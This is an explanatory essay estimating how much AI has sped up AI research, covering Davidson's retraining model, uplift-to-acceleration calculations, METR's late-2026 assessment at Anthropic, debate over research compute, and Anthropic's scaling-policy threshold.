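Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would delay the acceleration of AI progress. Davidson roughly guesses that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs also have to take half as long for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. This requires one more doubling of efficiency, so the total rises from five to six, a delay of only 20%. But if the pace would otherwise have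 doubled with every doubling of software, it now takes two doublings, so retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

This assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while a training run still takes 100 days and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Without retraining, the simulated explosion takes about five months. With retraining, it takes 16 months, or 10 if the first run takes 30 days. A company that automated its research unexpectedly might therefore have many more months of warning than one that had been preparing for it.

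In Forethought's larger simulations, adding retraining changed the chance of fitting three or ten years of progress into one year by at most two percentage points. One reason is that retraining limits slowdowns as well as speedups. When progress slows, the company can return to longer training runs, which produce better models and reduce the slowdown.

These estimates also assume that a company can keep shortening its training runs. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide training finely enough among their chips. Training runs probably have a minimum length, because their steps have to happen in order, and only faster chips or methods that need fewer steps would reduce it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", and argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could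 no longer reduce it. That might not happen until AI has improved enormously if the minimum is a few hours, but it could happen after only a few generations if the minimum is several weeks.

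## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Published figures for how much AI has sped up AI research range from about 1.1 times to 12 times, largely because they measure different things. Some measure the amount of code produced. Others measure uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's or engineer's output. Only a few measure acceleration, the factor by which overall AI progress has sped up. The amount of code usually rises more than researchers' output, which in turn rises more than the pace of progress.

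### From eight times the code to faster progress

In spring 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote most of it, and some of it was for tasks people would otherwise have skipped, so the increase probably overstates how much more productive engineers became.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, infers from the figure that uplift is plausibly above 2, though others at METR disagree. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as planning experiments, and coding then became instantaneous. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, output could at most double, by Amdahl's law, and engineers would have no use for eight times as much code. The extra code therefore suggests that code can partly replace other work, for example when an engineer runs ten quick pilots instead of thinking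 hard about which one to run.

The calculation is easiest if σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1. Engineers then keep spending half their time on each, so eight times the code makes research output √8, or about 2.8, times as high. Other values of σ change this result little. If coding speeds up just enough to produce eight times the code, research output is 2.7 times as high when σ is 0.5 and 2.9 times as high when σ is 2.

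The share of time that coding used to take matters much more. If it was only a quarter, uplift is about 1.7 with σ at 1. The calculation also assumes that all the extra code is useful. If half of it is useless, the effective increase in code is only fourfold, and an uplift of 2.8 falls to 2.

To get from uplift to acceleration, we also have to account for compute. Ryan Greenblatt does this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, using a simple version of the labour–compute formula:

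speed of software research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If everyone works four times as fast and compute for experiments doesn't change, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, which researchers' speed doesn't affect. AI progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. The same calculation with the uplift of 2.8 in Anthropic's example gives a factor of about 1.5.

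| Quantity | Starting from 8 times the code | Starting from 4 times the working speed |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | Not specified |
| Uplift | 2.8 | 4 |
| Speed of software research | 1.8 | 2.15 |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold uplift makes AI progress 1.3 times as fast with the lower exponent and 2.1 times as fast with the higher one. Doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3 times on the central guess, 21 times with an exponent of 0.3, and 3.7 times with 0.7.

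"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. In Greenblatt's calculation, it means that employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many employees would help much less, because they would have to coordinate. The claim is weaker still if it means that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. For example, an engineer might use Claude to make 40 charts in a day that would have taken a week by hand. Without Claude, the engineer might have made only the five that mattered and lost very little.

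### Why people misjudge their own speed

Most estimates of the speedup come from asking people. METR's best-known experiment, from early 2025, is a good reason to be careful with their answers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

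AI no longer slows developers down, since the tools have become much better. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had declined to submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment tended to miss the tasks where AI helped most. Recruiting for such trials gets harder as the tools improve, because fewer developers are willing to work without them.

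Surveys avoid that problem, but people can again misjudge themselves. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. A sample that large reduces random error but can't correct a mistake that most respondents make in the same direction.

In Anthropic's polls of its own staff, the reported uplift from AI has risen steadily. A LessWrong post by wunan relays an early poll in which heavy users of Claude reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The gap suggests that a few enthusiasts gave very high answers. In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, the typical answer was about 4. By October, the average uplift reported for the best internal model was about 12, based on informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji reactions.

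METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. The summary also counted one missing answer as a "no". Greenblatt complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about the April poll, not even the question or how long people spent answering. Greenblatt guessed at the time that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. An uplift of 1.55 would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

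METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the shortage of volunteers by giving everyone AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to do as well as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

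The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people with no AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast as they would be without AI. The task also had a clear score, and models do best on that kind of work. Still, a series of such comparisons could track uplift from one model to the next without relying on people's estimates of their own speed.

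### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models and worked from Anthropic's records of their performance.

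Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. The method, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if it wasn't tested on easy ones. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanation of the method. Few results connect the internal and public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

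One way to measure acceleration is to fit a straight line to scores before a certain date and another to scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

That is METR's main estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At this pace, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would previously have made in nearly two years. But Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

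Capability has no natural unit, so the index depends heavily on one of those assumptions, about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Solving the hardest tasks counts as a big advance if they are far harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, most of which fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. But scores from unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that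 a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after, could explain the public models' scores. The unreleased models' scores are hard to explain that way.

Drawing on the index and other evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have been slower. AP (2026) left out that caveat when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

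METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

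So far, AI mostly speeds up people's work. METR reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since rivals could use a list of what is slowing down a leading company. But the redactions leave the public with only a figure based on a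 somewhat fragile index, and METR's assurance that the hidden evidence supports it.

METR's word is easier to trust because it controlled its own conclusions and published criticism of Anthropic alongside the assessment. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Some caution is still warranted, because METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

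### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the uplift that METR's estimate would require. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If AI doubles the overall rate of progress through software alone, software has to improve more than twice as fast, since training compute is still growing at its old rate. Cotra allows for software improving 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.

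The required uplift then rises, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thinks it may need to be around 10 after several months. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported on Slack, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate.

Tadepalli (2026) questions that assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, extra compute for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

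Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K, and the company increases its research compute by the same factor. Research then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Under Greenblatt's assumptions, software research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double AI progress. That takes an uplift of 5.3 if compute stays the same, but only 2.5 if compute rises too. METR's finding could therefore be right even if Anthropic's researchers are much less than ten times as productive.

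With these exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. If we apply this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, AI's share falls to 44% and research compute accounts for 36%. The remaining 20% still comes from other factors, as in METR's estimate.

### Objections to the compute explanation

Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that it increased its research compute, but has no figures for how much it used. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, mentions some indirect support for this from METR's interviews. One researcher said that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were. But researchers may also be short of compute because their company hasn't added enough.

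Extra compute also gets more expensive if Anthropic has to take it from customers or training runs, so the company would add less of it and AI would deserve more of the credit. For example, if research compute grew only half as much as labour on a logarithmic scale, AI's share of the credit would be 57%. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic was slow to reallocate compute, since allocating it is one of the decisions leading companies care about most.

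The result also depends on the exponents. AI's share is 56% if labour's exponent is 0.7, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, and 24% if it is 0.3. Tadepalli argues that labour's true exponent is probably below 0.55, because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. This follows if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a company growing this quickly may not have found the best mix.

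A further objection is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made experiments so easy to set up, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the extra labour and the extra experiments, since Anthropic would have had neither without AI. Tadepalli acknowledges that METR may have counted this way. METR had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026.

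METR's way of counting makes sense for asking whether AI caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli's is more useful for asking whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If the uplift is 2.5 and research compute doesn't rise above its old trend, the same formula gives AI progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. How much of the acceleration compute explains also matters for regulation, because limits on research compute would slow progress more if that share is large.

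Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its research compute over time. A single figure wouldn't be enough, because Tadepalli's argument is about growth. Anthropic has proposed that leading companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI leads, and how well people oversee AI agents.

### How Anthropic's position changed

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

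In April, the company thought it was a long way from doubling its progress. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, it estimated that doubling would require roughly ten times as much uplift as AI provided then. The staff poll put that uplift at 4, so doubling would require about 40. Greenblatt thought about 5 would be enough and interpreted the AI Futures Project's model as requiring around 8.

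By August, the company's public risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said a speedup above 2x was plausible.

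METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

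The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it mattered because the policy has a cut-off at 2, and readers of the public report could easily have thought Anthropic was comfortably below it. About six weeks before METR published its assessment, the Opus 5.5 system card gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, which did little to clarify how close Anthropic was to the cut-off.

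Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In the filing for its stock market listing in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic (November 2026) said in its amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

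The policy allows this, since either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. Acting before the evidence is conclusive is also sensible, because a company that waited for a clear doubling in its benchmark scores might find out many months late. But Anthropic's statement isn't independent confirmation that its research was already going twice as fast in November.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

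Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published anything comparable to METR's assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, but that report was about AI agents deliberately causing harm inside a company and didn't estimate how much AI had sped up research.

The closest evidence from OpenAI is the prediction error that Pachocki reported for its models. Cotra and Denain found that since early 2026 this error has fallen seven times as fast as before. The faster fall could have causes other than AI doing research, so it is weak evidence of how much AI has sped up research.

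Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry in four measures of capability by testing which curves best predicted data not used to fit them. Progress sped up on three of the four: its capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seem to have caused the acceleration. A new way of training and using models can therefore speed up progress sharply even if AI does little of the research, which is a reason to be careful about crediting AI with Anthropic's acceleration based on benchmark scores alone.

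Revenue figures have a different problem, because the combined total can accelerate even if each company keeps growing at its old rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total would have sped up anyway as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

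The estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models included is therefore the best available hint that Anthropic may be unusual. It might also mean the index exaggerates Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without similar data from its competitors.

### Why a twofold acceleration can fade

A company can double its rate of progress without starting a self-sustaining loop. In the growth equation for software, suppose λ is 1, β is 0.8, and a growing human staff has been tripling software efficiency every year. AI tools then double everyone's output once and never improve. Software at first improves twice as fast, but ideas also get harder to find sooner. Progress is only about 1.26 times as fast after one year as before the tools arrived, and 1.09 times as fast after two.

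The company's software stays about 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to nine or ten months of ordinary progress. But the acceleration fades because the tools' contribution doesn't keep growing as the software improves. This happens even though r is 1.25 in the example, which would be enough for an explosion if AI did all the research and compute weren't a constraint.

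To keep software improving twice as fast, research effort has to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the human staff grows 2.4-fold a year, so AI's uplift also has to grow 2.4-fold a year just to maintain that pace, and faster to accelerate further. The uplift reported in Anthropic's polls rose from about 4 in April to about 12 in October, which would be more than enough if the polls were reliable. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 also suggests that newer models add substantially to uplift, at least on one kind of engineering task.

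Cotra thinks the growth in uplift could compound very quickly, because better models speed up researchers, who then build still better models sooner. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks the assessment puts progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which makes such rapid progress easier to believe. But the extrapolation assumes that labour keeps getting faster on the more important parts of training, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the feedback loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

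Anthropic's benchmark scores aren't yet enough to distinguish between these possibilities. A fit with one slope before October 2025 and another afterwards can show that progress sped up, but over the first year, a one-off gain that takes two years to fade would look much like the start of a compounding loop. Another year of scores would help, especially alongside figures for research compute. If progress kept speeding up while compute grew no faster than before, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than the doubling so far.
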